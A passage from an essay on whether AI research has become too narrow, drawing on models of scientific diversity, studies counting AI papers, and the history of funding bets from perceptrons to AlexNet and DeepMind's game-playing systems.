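Stubbornness had the same effect in the 2010 simulations, because doctors with strong initial opinions also kept both drugs in use for longer. But stubborn doctors in a poorly connected network often failed to agree at all. Zollman concluded that a community needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. The literature review *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* adds that the mechanisms that produce transient diversity can do harm when a community is slow to adopt a successful theory.

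Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with other numbers and found that small changes could remove the benefit of slower communication. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference between the drugs, the fully connected network was right 99.12% of the time and took about 20 rounds, while the ring was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

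Slower communication therefore helps only when few researchers, little data or nearly equal options make learning hard. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues would rather have some people keep testing the less popular option, or have the community demand more evidence before dropping it. Neither remedy requires anyone to ignore good data.

Small AI experiments are easy to learn from because thousands of people can run and repeat them, so slowing the exchange of their results would probably just waste time. Large experiments are harder to learn from. Only a handful of labs can train a frontier model, so one lab's disappointing run could put all the others off a good idea. SSI's secrecy gives some protection against this, since nobody can copy its conclusions. LeCun's approach is closer to the remedy that Rosenstock and colleagues recommend, because he publishes his group's work while remaining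 unimpressed by language models.

### Rivals who choose the same project

Economists studying competition have raised a similar concern. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) modelled two rivals in a winner-takes-all race where society benefits only from the best result. They concluded that the rivals choose projects that are too similar.

Suppose two firms are competing for a prize, and each can pursue a standard project with a 40% chance of success. If both choose it, they succeed or fail together, and each has a 20% chance of the prize. If the second firm instead tries an unusual project at the same cost, with an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one firm succeeds rises from 40% to 52%. But the second firm's own chance of the prize falls to 16%, while its rival's rises to 36%. The second firm therefore stays with the standard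 project, because the benefit of switching would go to its rival.

Dasgupta and Maskin favor diversification except when increasing returns to scale outweigh its benefits, in which case they think society should pursue only one project. They also found that races push firms to spend too much and often to take too much risk.

Other models qualify this result. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society care about similarity between projects for its own sake. Dasgupta and Maskin agree that firms would diversify on their own if unusual projects were as cheap and as promising as standard ones. Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, found that fiercer competition increases the variety of projects, and that a merger reduces both variety and duplication. If that holds for AI, the growing number of labs should make research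 more varied.

Rivals can also crowd onto the same problem. Two researchers, for example, might each choose between a problem worth 150 and one worth 100. Each has a 40% chance of solving either problem, and if both work on the same one, the chance that somebody solves it is 60%. The expected total is 100 if they split up and 90 if they both work on the bigger problem. But each expects 45 from sharing the bigger problem and only 40 from working on the smaller one alone, so both choose the bigger one.

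This example comes from the model in *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), where Hopenhayn and Squintani show that patents don't solve the problem. A patent gives someone a right to a solution, but nobody owns an open problem, so nobody can limit how many people work on it. They suggest subsidising the less profitable lines of research. Programming agents, which several leading labs sell, may be an example of an overcrowded line.

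### Counting papers

These models explain how a field could become too narrow. The best-known attempt to measure whether AI research has done so is by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, who released a first version in 2020. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out those about AI. A program then sorted the papers' vocabulary into topics by finding words that tend to appear together. After discarding generic topics, they had 557 left, and they measured diversity in three ways:

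- Balance is how evenly research is spread over topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher total means more concentration.
- Weitzman diversity adds up the distances between topics and ignores their sizes. It comes from Martin Weitzman, the economist behind the search rule. Topics that rarely appear in the same paper count as far apart.
- Rao–Stirling diversity combines the two. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results.

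A field with 98% of its papers on deep learning and the rest spread over twenty unusual ideas could score well on Weitzman's measure but badly on the other two.

Klinger and colleagues found that AI research became much more diverse after 2012 but stopped diversifying in 2017, as measured by balance and Rao–Stirling diversity. Weitzman's measure levelled off earlier. When they repeated the analysis with other methods, they again found stagnation and in some cases a decline. These results are weaker evidence of narrowing than the paper's title might suggest, but diversity stalled while the number of papers was growing very quickly.

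Klinger and colleagues found that companies' research was less diverse than other research on all three measures. Companies did relatively little work on symbolic methods, health or ethics. Papers involving a company got about twice as many citations, even after adjustment for year and subject. Research at some elite American universities, including MIT and Stanford, also looked narrow, though those estimates are imprecise.

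All of this predates ChatGPT, and most newer measurements do point towards concentration. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks five publication venues from 2017 to 2025 and finds that topic rankings changed abruptly at all of them after 2022. At one language-processing venue, papers on large language models rose sharply to about 445 in 2025, while work on older tasks such as recognising names in text stayed flat. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models were shifting the topics of 77 computer science conferences.

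*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the words and technical terms that papers use. Physics and mathematics papers were about as varied after 2022 as before, but computer science papers grew more alike, which the study attributes to the field concentrating on areas such as deep learning and generative AI. Much of the similarity between papers came from their format, however, so this kind of measure requires careful interpretation.

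Results differ on when AI research began to narrow. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divides AI research into 150 topics and finds that inequality between them fell until around 2012 and then rose. Klinger and colleagues found that research became more balanced in the years just after 2012. The difference may be entirely due to the two studies using different papers and topics, which suggests that the date when narrowing began depends heavily on how it is measured.

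One recent measurement shows no narrowing. *Paper Espresso* (2026), which describes a tool for keeping up with AI papers, reports that topic entropy, another measure of balance, held steady at about 7.9 bits, equivalent to roughly 240 equally common topics. Yet five broad topics covered more than 56% of its 13,388 papers. The entropy calculation must treat closely related labels as separate topics, because the tool merges labels into only 15 to 20 clusters a month, and 20 clusters can't give more than 4.3 bits.

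Topics are a poor guide to paradigms. A paper on translating Swahili and one on spotting tumours may both train a transformer, so a field can look varied while relying on one method. Shares of papers can also make an approach seem to be declining when it is growing. If a field grows tenfold and an approach's share falls from 10% to 2%, the number of papers on that approach doubles. Counting papers also treats a student's experiment the same as a billion-dollar training run and leaves out work that labs keep secret.

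### Chips and benchmarks

In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for the advantage that ideas gain when they suit existing chips. As Klinger and colleagues summarise her argument, researchers had introduced many of deep learning's key ideas by the 1980s but couldn't use them at scale until the 2010s. By then they had large datasets, better software and graphics processors originally built for video games.

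A graphics processor does the same simple arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, and neural networks consist mostly of such arithmetic. A program that follows chains of rules branches repeatedly, which leaves much of the chip idle. Transformers also suit these chips better than LSTMs do, because in training a transformer can process all the words of a passage together, while an LSTM has to process them in order.

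If a new method needed half as many operations as a transformer but used the chip only a tenth as efficiently, it would cost five times as much to run, and a researcher comparing results per dollar would reject it. Meanwhile, the winning method attracts money, data and better software, so its lead grows. This hardware lottery, in which a method can win because it suits the available chips, is a good reason not to treat today's ranking of methods as final. But it doesn't show which losing methods deserve another chance, and some would presumably do badly on any chip.

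Benchmarks can have a similar effect. Methods such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks faded quickly when deep learning took off around 2014. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports that Koch and Peterson partly blame tests that reward accuracy, which deep learning can reliably increase through scale. They argue that if scientists need a record score to publish in a good journal, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". The criticism is fair, although accuracy was also what most people wanted from a program that recognises faces or translates documents.

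### Who pays for variety

In the example of the two firms, the first gains 16 percentage points if its rival tries something different, and the rival loses only four. The first firm could therefore pay its rival to do so, and both would be better off. Alphabet's stakes in SSI and Discovery Loop look a little like such payments.

Venture capital has funded some variety, including JEPA at AMI and new learning algorithms at Core Automation. But by Radical Ventures' count, the neolabs aiming at general intelligence have raised only about 4% as much as the frontier labs. Even that figure overstates the funding for different paradigms, since World Labs is building its world model with a transformer. Investors also usually want their money back within about ten years, so they are poorly suited to backing ideas that need twenty years to develop.

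Governments can wait longer for results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes China as funding several routes to AGI at once. It was responding to articles by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, that criticised the United States for focusing narrowly on AGI and praised China for putting AI to practical use. CSET agrees that American companies' focus on language models distracts them from alternatives, but says China is still pursuing AGI too.

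According to CSET, China backs large models like DeepSeek's alongside brain-inspired AI, hybrids that use brain–computer interfaces, and embodied AI, which learns continuously by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI, partly because the physical world supplies endless data. CSET says China has already taken steps to combine practical AI with this research across an entire city. CSET wants the United States to use national resources to support several approaches too.

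CSET doesn't say how much each route receives, so brain-inspired AI might be getting a tenth of the money or a thousandth. The Chinese models that compete at the frontier are still large transformers. China's policy is decent evidence that a government can fund several routes, but not yet that the alternatives to large transformers make progress toward AGI.

Klinger and colleagues also want long-term public funding for methods that trail the dominant one, more compute for academics, and benchmarks that test other methods' strengths. They acknowledge several obstacles. Politicians who want economic results soon will back whatever already works. Researchers know better than officials how unusual their own projects are, and can exaggerate it to win a grant. Public research budgets are small compared with those of the big technology companies.

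A funder with a small budget has to choose between supporting many neglected approaches thinly and supporting a few properly. The better choice depends on which of Kitcher's two curves applies. Suppose there are four independent approaches, each as promising as B in the earlier examples, and enough money for four groups. On the curve that starts slowly, putting one group on each approach gives about a 17% chance that at least one succeeds, while putting all four groups on one approach gives 30%. On the curve that rises fastest at the start, spreading the groups gives about 39% and concentrating them gives 26%. A government that wants variety therefore needs some idea of how much an approach costs to test before it can spend the money well.

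### When narrowing makes sense

Suppose years of success persuade everyone in the first ten-group example that A's prospects have risen from 0.6 to 0.85 and B's have fallen from 0.3 to 0.05. The best split then moves from six groups on A and four on B to eight and two. The field would be less diverse by a measure of balance, but it would be right to accept that loss. Putting all ten groups on A would now leave the chance of success only about two percentage points below that of the best split, compared with 23 before.

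Language models have succeeded at a great many tasks since 2017, and researchers would have been foolish not to move towards them. We can't tell from the paper counts how much of the shift was this sensible response and how much was herding, because the counts show what researchers worked on but not how good the neglected alternatives were. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some diversity may exist only because of inertia, or because some academics lack the skills and equipment to use the best methods.

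*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) offers the best reply. It finds that attention has narrowed since 2017 and that more than half of all authors who change fields move into AI. It argues that concentration can be efficient while a paradigm is working, but that its successor has to be built from ideas that somebody kept working on in the meantime. Citation patterns and peer reviewers don't reliably identify those ideas in advance, so the field needs to pursue a variety of ideas.

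A few people may be enough to keep an idea alive. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be strong enough to move continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thought this was better for geology than unanimity, even if du Toit was unreasonable as an individual. But du Toit could do much of his work by comparing rocks in Africa and South America. Someone who wants to develop a serious rival to the transformer may need thousands of GPUs, so even a small minority is expensive to maintain.

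## Could the winning approach have been recognised early?

Most researchers gave up on neural networks in the 1960s, much as most geologists once rejected continental drift. A few went on developing them, and since 2012 they have displaced almost every rival. Funders in 1969 or 1995 did not have Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which makes this outcome look nearly inevitable. To judge whether they could have done better, we need to know what researchers understood when each bet was placed, who paid for it, who kept the alternatives going, and what finally settled the matter.

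### Perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell's aeronautical laboratory, presented the perceptron in 1958, with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). In its simplest form, this early neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, θ. Otherwise it outputs 0. With two inputs, it outputs 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

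If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the perceptron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights can do a task, his training rule will find one in a finite number of steps.

For some very simple tasks, no setting of w₁, w₂ and θ works. Suppose the perceptron should output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Then w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ, and θ can't be negative, because the output must be 0 when both inputs are 0. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, so the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

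An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves this by detecting when both inputs are 1 and suppressing the output. But nobody had a reliable way to train these "hidden" units. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, found from researchers' papers and from interviews that they knew this early on. A 1961 review used this example, and Rosenblatt's own 1962 book listed 15 unsolved problems. He found two especially baffling: separating a figure from its background, and recognising abstract relations between objects.

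The usual story is that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT ended neural network research in 1969 by proving in their book *Perceptrons* that single-layer perceptrons had severe limits. Minsky gave a similar account in 1981, saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book put a stop to them.

The dates don't fit that explanation, because two of the three main American groups had left the field before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford couldn't find a good way to train multilayer networks and moved to antennas and telephone systems, where its single-layer method worked well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding in 1966 and turned to robots that used symbolic AI. Only Rosenblatt was still working on perceptrons, and Marvin Denicoff, who had been at ONR, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more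 money "well before" the book.

Denicoff said ONR could offer sums of $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. Marshall Yovits, another former ONR official, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. A Cornell colleague, however, said Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and that the money "melted like summer snow" after the Mansfield Amendment required Pentagon-funded research to have direct military relevance.

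The accounts conflict on the amounts, though the colleague may have been counting Rosenblatt's other projects. None of the three blames the book. Denicoff and Yovits were recalling their own agency's decisions about 20 years later, so they had a reason to think it had missed nothing. But their accounts fit the dates when the other groups left.

Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* probably did more to discourage new researchers than to reduce funding. Minsky said that he and Papert had solved all the easy problems, so beginners had nothing to start on. Their proofs covered only single-layer machines, and both they and their critics were guessing about networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert's "intuitive judgement" was that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that the potential of perceptrons was still mostly unexplored.

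Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the pessimistic guess became the official verdict because symbolic AI was by then an established field with its own funding and authority. This seems to explain why so few people checked the guess. But there was also a decent technical reason for pessimism, since all three groups had studied how to train multilayer networks and none had found a dependable method.

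A funder in 1969 therefore had good reason to refuse Rosenblatt a big machine. The field lacked a training method, and a few people could have looked for one for very little money. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, and for the next decade only scattered individuals worked on neural networks, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan.

### Expert systems and two national programmes

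Symbolic AI, meanwhile, was producing results. DENDRAL, a program begun at Stanford in 1965, worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements and rivalled expert chemists on some classes of compound. It took almost ten years to develop, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). MYCIN, the program for diagnosing blood infections, kept its rules separate from the part that reasoned with them, so other people could replace the medical rules with their own. Companies began to sell such "expert systems", and the computer maker DEC used one to configure customers' orders. Anyone comparing the two approaches in 1982 would have found that symbolic AI had working products and its rival had hardly any.

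That year Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project. Its research institute, ICOT, held in *Aim of the Project* that logical inference from stored knowledge would be the core of future computing. An ordinary computer's basic operations are steps like adding two numbers. ICOT wanted machines built for deduction, with many processors working at once on steps such as deriving "this is a mammal" from "every whale is a mammal" and "this is a whale".

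ICOT built these machines, the largest with 512 processors, and the project cost about ¥54 billion over 11 years, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. That was roughly $400 million. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a New York Times report from June 1992, when the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The newspaper judged that the project's approach had seemed wise in 1982 but was at odds with the computer industry's direction ten years later.

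Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, grants that critics could accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog ordinary microprocessors, which had become faster every year. The project had in effect tried to win the hardware lottery by building hardware to suit its own approach. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, thought its more lasting achievement was training a generation of computer scientists and getting engineers from rival companies to talk to one another.

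Specialists in logic liked the results better than the newspapers did. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) praised ICOT for showing that logic could serve as one framework for designing both hardware and software. By the paradigm's own standards, the project had done rather well. Reviewers who share a project's assumptions can judge whether it put them into practice, but they are less likely to notice that few people want the result.

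DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, partly in response to Japan, and spent $1 billion on it over 11 years. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe a plan to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together until they produced machine intelligence. Three military projects were meant to show that the plan worked: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and software for managing battles.

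Expert systems and computer vision, which had looked the most promising, were the most disappointing. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. The battle management project produced two useful planning systems for the navy, and speech recognition met or beat its targets. Roland and Shiman relay a claim that logistics software used in the 1991 Gulf War justified all the programme's spending on AI. By then DARPA had quietly changed the goal from machine intelligence to faster computers.

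Roland and Shiman blame Strategic Computing's plan as much as its technology. The Apollo programme could schedule its work because its components existed or were within reach. Strategic Computing had to invent its components, and no schedule could guarantee that a vision system would arrive in time for the vehicle that needed it. Strategic Computing also went through at least eight management schemes, so DARPA might have got more from the same bets with steadier management.

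Expert systems, then the favoured approach, drew early warnings. In 1985 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called them the first real commercial products of about 25 years of AI research, but said it would take "fundamental breakthroughs" to overcome their serious weaknesses. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, called them brittle because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless. But these warnings didn't show which rival approach to back. Expert systems were a poor route to general intelligence, but they remained useful products, and the National Research Council cites an estimate that more than 12,000 were in use in the late 1990s.

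### Cyc

Many researchers thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. MYCIN could identify a bacterium, but its rules didn't include the fact that patients are people. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project to supply the missing knowledge by hand. The project began at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

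Lenat's staff wrote everyday facts in formal logic, including many too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia. The program, Cyc, then drew conclusions from them, and the staff corrected any that looked silly. In one well-known case, Cyc's knowledge base included the facts that people have no electrical parts and that a man called Fred was holding an electric razor. The program generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. The staff had to fix such mistakes one at a time by adding the missing knowledge.

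In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it could learn the rest by reading. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc held around 30 million assertions, and outside estimates put the effort at about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Not every assertion is a rule, so the two counts aren't exactly comparable, but the original estimate was clearly far too low, and Cyc still wasn't learning on its own.

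The consortium's member companies funded Cyc at first. From the mid-1990s Lenat's own company, Cycorp, relied on government and commercial contracts, so some customers found Cyc useful enough to sustain it for decades. No single experiment ended the wider ambition, and its supporters could always say that the threshold was a few million facts away. Advocates of further scaling also appeal to thresholds, but they can point to a loss that falls as spending rises. Cyc had no comparable public measure, so it was hard for its backers and critics to tell whether it was getting closer. Language models have since picked up a great deal of common sense by learning to predict text.

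### Speech recognition

Speech recognition is the field where an alert funder had the best chance of recognising the winning approach. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts of ARPA began a five-year programme costing $3 million a year, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

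Most of the teams tried to give the computer the knowledge that a human listener has, such as the rules of English and what the speaker was likely to be talking about. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, one of the main contractors, used statistics instead. So did a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek. Their method looks for the sequence of words, W, that is most probable given the recorded sound, A. By Bayes' rule, this is the sequence with the highest value of

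P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, which researchers estimate from recordings. The second is the probability that someone would say those words at all, which they estimate by counting how often words follow one another in ordinary text. "Two" and "too" sound the same, so the first factor can't separate them. But "too" follows "I want to go" far more often than "two" does, so the second factor can separate them without anyone writing a rule about adverbs. The method also improves as researchers collect more text, whereas improving a rule-based system requires writing more rules.

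HARPY, the system that came closest to ARPA's target, built on the work of the Bakers, two students on the edge of a programme that mostly pursued other approaches. ARPA still ended the programme without the planned second phase, because no one had settled in advance how to run the tests and people disagreed about whether the systems had passed.

IBM carried on, and the Bakers joined it in 1975. Their program there could recognise continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but it took about an hour to decode a sentence. For a five-second sentence, that was 720 times slower than real time. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, the gap would close in about 14 years. A research manager could measure this gap and estimate when it would close. Nobody could do that for perceptrons in 1969, because progress on them required a new idea.

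The Bakers left IBM in 1979 because they thought it was taking too long to sell anything. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and in 1997 the company launched a program that let people dictate to a personal computer by speaking naturally. IBM released a similar program a month later.

Shared tests helped settle the argument. When DARPA returned to speech in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing, it agreed the evaluation methods with researchers beforehand, and annual evaluations gave every team the same tasks and materials. Teams could see which methods worked and quickly adopted them. The National Research Council adds that these evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches, and some evidence supports this worry. Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan had combined neural networks with the statistical method by about 1990, but most groups did not adopt the combination for the next two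 decades. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a much deeper network in the same role and cut the error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%.

### From backpropagation to support vector machines

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published backpropagation, the training method that the perceptron researchers had lacked. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect on it and doesn't show which way to adjust a hidden unit. Backpropagation replaces the jump with a smooth curve. It compares the network's answer with the correct one, then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

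Paul Werbos described how to train neural networks with backpropagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but hardly anyone noticed. The field didn't use the idea for about 12 years, largely because so few people were looking for such a method.

Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to read handwriting, and by the end of the 1990s their system was processing more than 10% of the cheques in the United States. Yet many machine learning researchers were moving to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. Training a support vector machine always finds the best solution for the chosen settings, while backpropagation can get stuck at a poor one. Support vector machines also had a strong mathematical theory and worked well with a few thousand examples.

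In a comparison that the Bell Labs researchers published in 1998, LeCun's network and a support vector machine each misread about 0.8% of a standard set of handwritten digits when both trained with extra, distorted copies of the images. Given equal accuracy, it was reasonable to prefer the support vector machine, which was easier to train and better understood.

In 1995, two people at Bell Labs who knew neural networks and support vector machines about as well as anyone made written bets about the future of neural networks, and both lost. Larry Jackel, who ran the department, bet a fancy dinner that by 2000 there would be a good theoretical explanation of why big neural networks work. Vladimir Vapnik, an inventor of support vector machines, bet another dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would be using networks like those of 1995.

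### CIFAR and AlexNet

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a programme on neural computation under Hinton, who had moved to Toronto in 1987. Press accounts put its budget at about $400,000 a year. The programme brought together a small group that included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and paid for meetings. It gave them a community that took neural networks seriously when they were having trouble publishing on the subject. Most of the money for their salaries and laboratories came from elsewhere.

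The group's best-known early advance came in 2006, when Hinton and colleagues found a way to train deep networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data before applying backpropagation. This revived interest in deep networks, but researchers soon found that the layer-by-layer stage was usually unnecessary with enough labelled data. CIFAR had backed the right people and the right broad approach, but this technique was obsolete within a decade.

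The labelled data came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues published in 2009. They had paid tens of thousands of people online to sort the pictures. The annual ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million of the pictures in 1,000 categories. An entry could make five guesses for each test picture and scored an error if none was right. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

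In 2012 two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet contest with AlexNet, a network with 60 million weights. Their error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They got this result by averaging several networks, some of which had also trained on additional ImageNet pictures. Without those pictures the rate was 16.4%. The contest had a common test set and many strong competitors, so a margin of about ten points was very hard to explain away. Most computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years.

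### Why a fair test had to wait

Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, which Krizhevsky ran in under a week on two graphics cards. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1986, could do at most about 1.9 × 10⁹ operations a second, so it would have needed more than eight years at full speed.

Suitable data would have been just as hard to find. Caltech-101, a popular test for image recognition in the mid-2000s, contained about 9,000 pictures, which a network with 60 million weights could easily have memorised. Researchers could therefore compare methods only on small problems, where support vector machines worked best. Neural networks gained more from extra data and compute, but researchers couldn't see this advantage until they had enough of both.

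Neural networks in the 1980s needed better techniques as well as more data and compute. As backpropagation carries the error signal back through a layer, it multiplies the signal by the slope of the activation function, the curve that converts a unit's input into its output. The function most people used in the 1980s has a slope of at most 1/4, so after eight layers this factor alone shrinks the signal to 1/65,536 of its size or less, and the early layers learn extremely slowly. AlexNet used a simpler function whose slope is 1 whenever a unit is active, and Krizhevsky found that this made training about six times as fast on a smaller problem. Funding a supercomputer for Hinton in 1986 would have led to some progress, but probably not to AlexNet.

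DARPA took an interest in neural networks in the late 1980s, but Roland and Shiman say the subject had faded again before Strategic Computing ended. Japan's Real World Computing project, the successor to the Fifth Generation, included neural networks from its start in 1992 but ran for about ten years without a comparable breakthrough. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a funder has chosen the wrong approach or is 20 years early with the right one.

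By 2011 a careful observer had better evidence. Microsoft had published its speech recognition results. In Switzerland, Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues had used graphics cards to train large networks with plain backpropagation, one of which recognised traffic signs more accurately than people in a contest that summer. Someone following this work could have moved money into neural networks a year or two before AlexNet. Before about 2009, anyone certain that neural networks would win was relying mostly on faith, though they turned out to be right.

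### Cheap survival and long odds

The programmes differed enormously in cost. These figures are approximate and ignore inflation:

| Programme | Main bet | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA speech programme, 1971–76 | Mostly linguistic knowledge | $15 million | $3 million |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Logical inference | $400 million | $36 million |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Several routes to machine intelligence | $1 billion | $91 million |
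| Cyc, 1984–2023 | Common sense written by hand | $200 million | $5 million |
| CIFAR's programme, up to AlexNet, 2004–12 | Neural networks | $3 million | $0.4 million |

CIFAR's programme cost about a three-hundredth as much as Strategic Computing, but this comparison exaggerates the value of small grants because it leaves out most of what AlexNet depended on. Universities paid the researchers, Bell Labs had funded years of work on handwriting recognition, and video gamers had in effect financed the chips. CIFAR's money helped a research community survive until these could be combined, which was valuable but different from developing a technology.

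On the whole, the large programmes put most faith in methods that later lost, though these were roughly the methods most experts at the time would have recommended. Governments may find it hard to avoid following prevailing opinion, because to spend $1 billion they have to persuade many people that the plan is sound, and they can rarely do that with an unfashionable idea. Strategic Computing did better where it ran several lines of work and tested them regularly, as it did in speech. These cases are therefore clearer evidence against committing a huge sum to one untested plan than against public money or large budgets.

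Patient support for a minority approach usually fails. In the early 1990s the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, an artificial life system in which small programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for computer time. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that a 1996 textbook by the philosopher Andy Clark listed three main approaches to AI: symbolic AI, neural networks and artificial life, defined broadly enough to include genetic algorithms. A funder who read Clark and wanted to support minority approaches could well have given artificial life as much as neural networks. Artificial life still has devoted researchers, but it hasn't produced anything close to a general AI.

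Numenta, a company that Jeff Hawkins co-founded in 2005, a year after CIFAR's programme began, also took its inspiration from the brain. It spent well over a decade on a theory of how the cortex learns, but its networks never became serious rivals to those trained with backpropagation. Even Rosenblatt pursued an unsuccessful line of research in the 1960s, on whether learned behaviour could pass from one rat to another through brain extracts.

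Nobody could reliably tell these ideas apart in advance, so a fair estimate of the cost of sustaining neural network research should include the cost of sustaining the others. Supporting 20 unfashionable approaches at CIFAR's rate from 1986 to 2012 would have cost about $208 million, or half the cost of the Fifth Generation. That still looks like a bargain if neural networks were among the 20, but otherwise it looks like a waste.

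These few cases can't show how often such a policy works. They are famous because of how they ended, and historians seldom write about small programmes that spent years on a hopeless idea. The verdicts also depend on when someone writes them. A historian of AI writing in 1980 would have praised ARPA for turning Rosenblatt down.

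## What AI labs' bets have returned since 2012

After AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, technology companies rushed to hire neural network researchers. Google bought Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever's three-person company in 2013 and DeepMind in January 2014. Facebook, now Meta, hired LeCun in December 2013 to lead a new lab, FAIR. OpenAI was founded in 2015. All these labs bet on neural networks and differed mainly in what they wanted the networks to learn from. For several years, the most admired results came from games.

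### DeepMind's bet on games

DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build AGI, and within three years the lab was concentrating on reinforcement learning (RL). Games suited RL because they provide unlimited practice and an exact score.

In 2013 the lab published a network that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen. The network estimated Q(s, a), the points a player could expect to collect after taking action a when the screen showed s. After each move, training pulled this estimate towards

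r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the number of points just gained, s′ is the next screen, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The constant γ is slightly less than 1, so points gained later count a little less. In effect, the network corrects each guess with a guess made one move later.

By 2015 the researchers had applied the same design and settings to 49 games, and the system reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to get past several hazards and fetch a key before scoring anything, so random play almost never earned a reward for the system to learn from.

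These results were decent evidence for concentrating on RL, because one method had learned dozens of tasks without task-specific programming. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said that he sold DeepMind to Google mostly to get access to Google's computing power, although Meta had offered more.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind then took on StarCraft II, in which players command dozens of units at once and can't see most of the map. It trained a league of agents, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. By late 2019 the resulting system, AlphaStar, ranked above 99.8% of human players. Practice alone had been enough for Go, but AlphaStar had started by imitating nearly a million human games, and it did much worse without them in DeepMind's tests.

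DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. Soon afterwards, DeepMind stopped taking on game projects on this scale. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, rising costs had pushed DeepMind from prestige projects towards work with commercial uses, such as predicting protein shapes.

### From games to proteins

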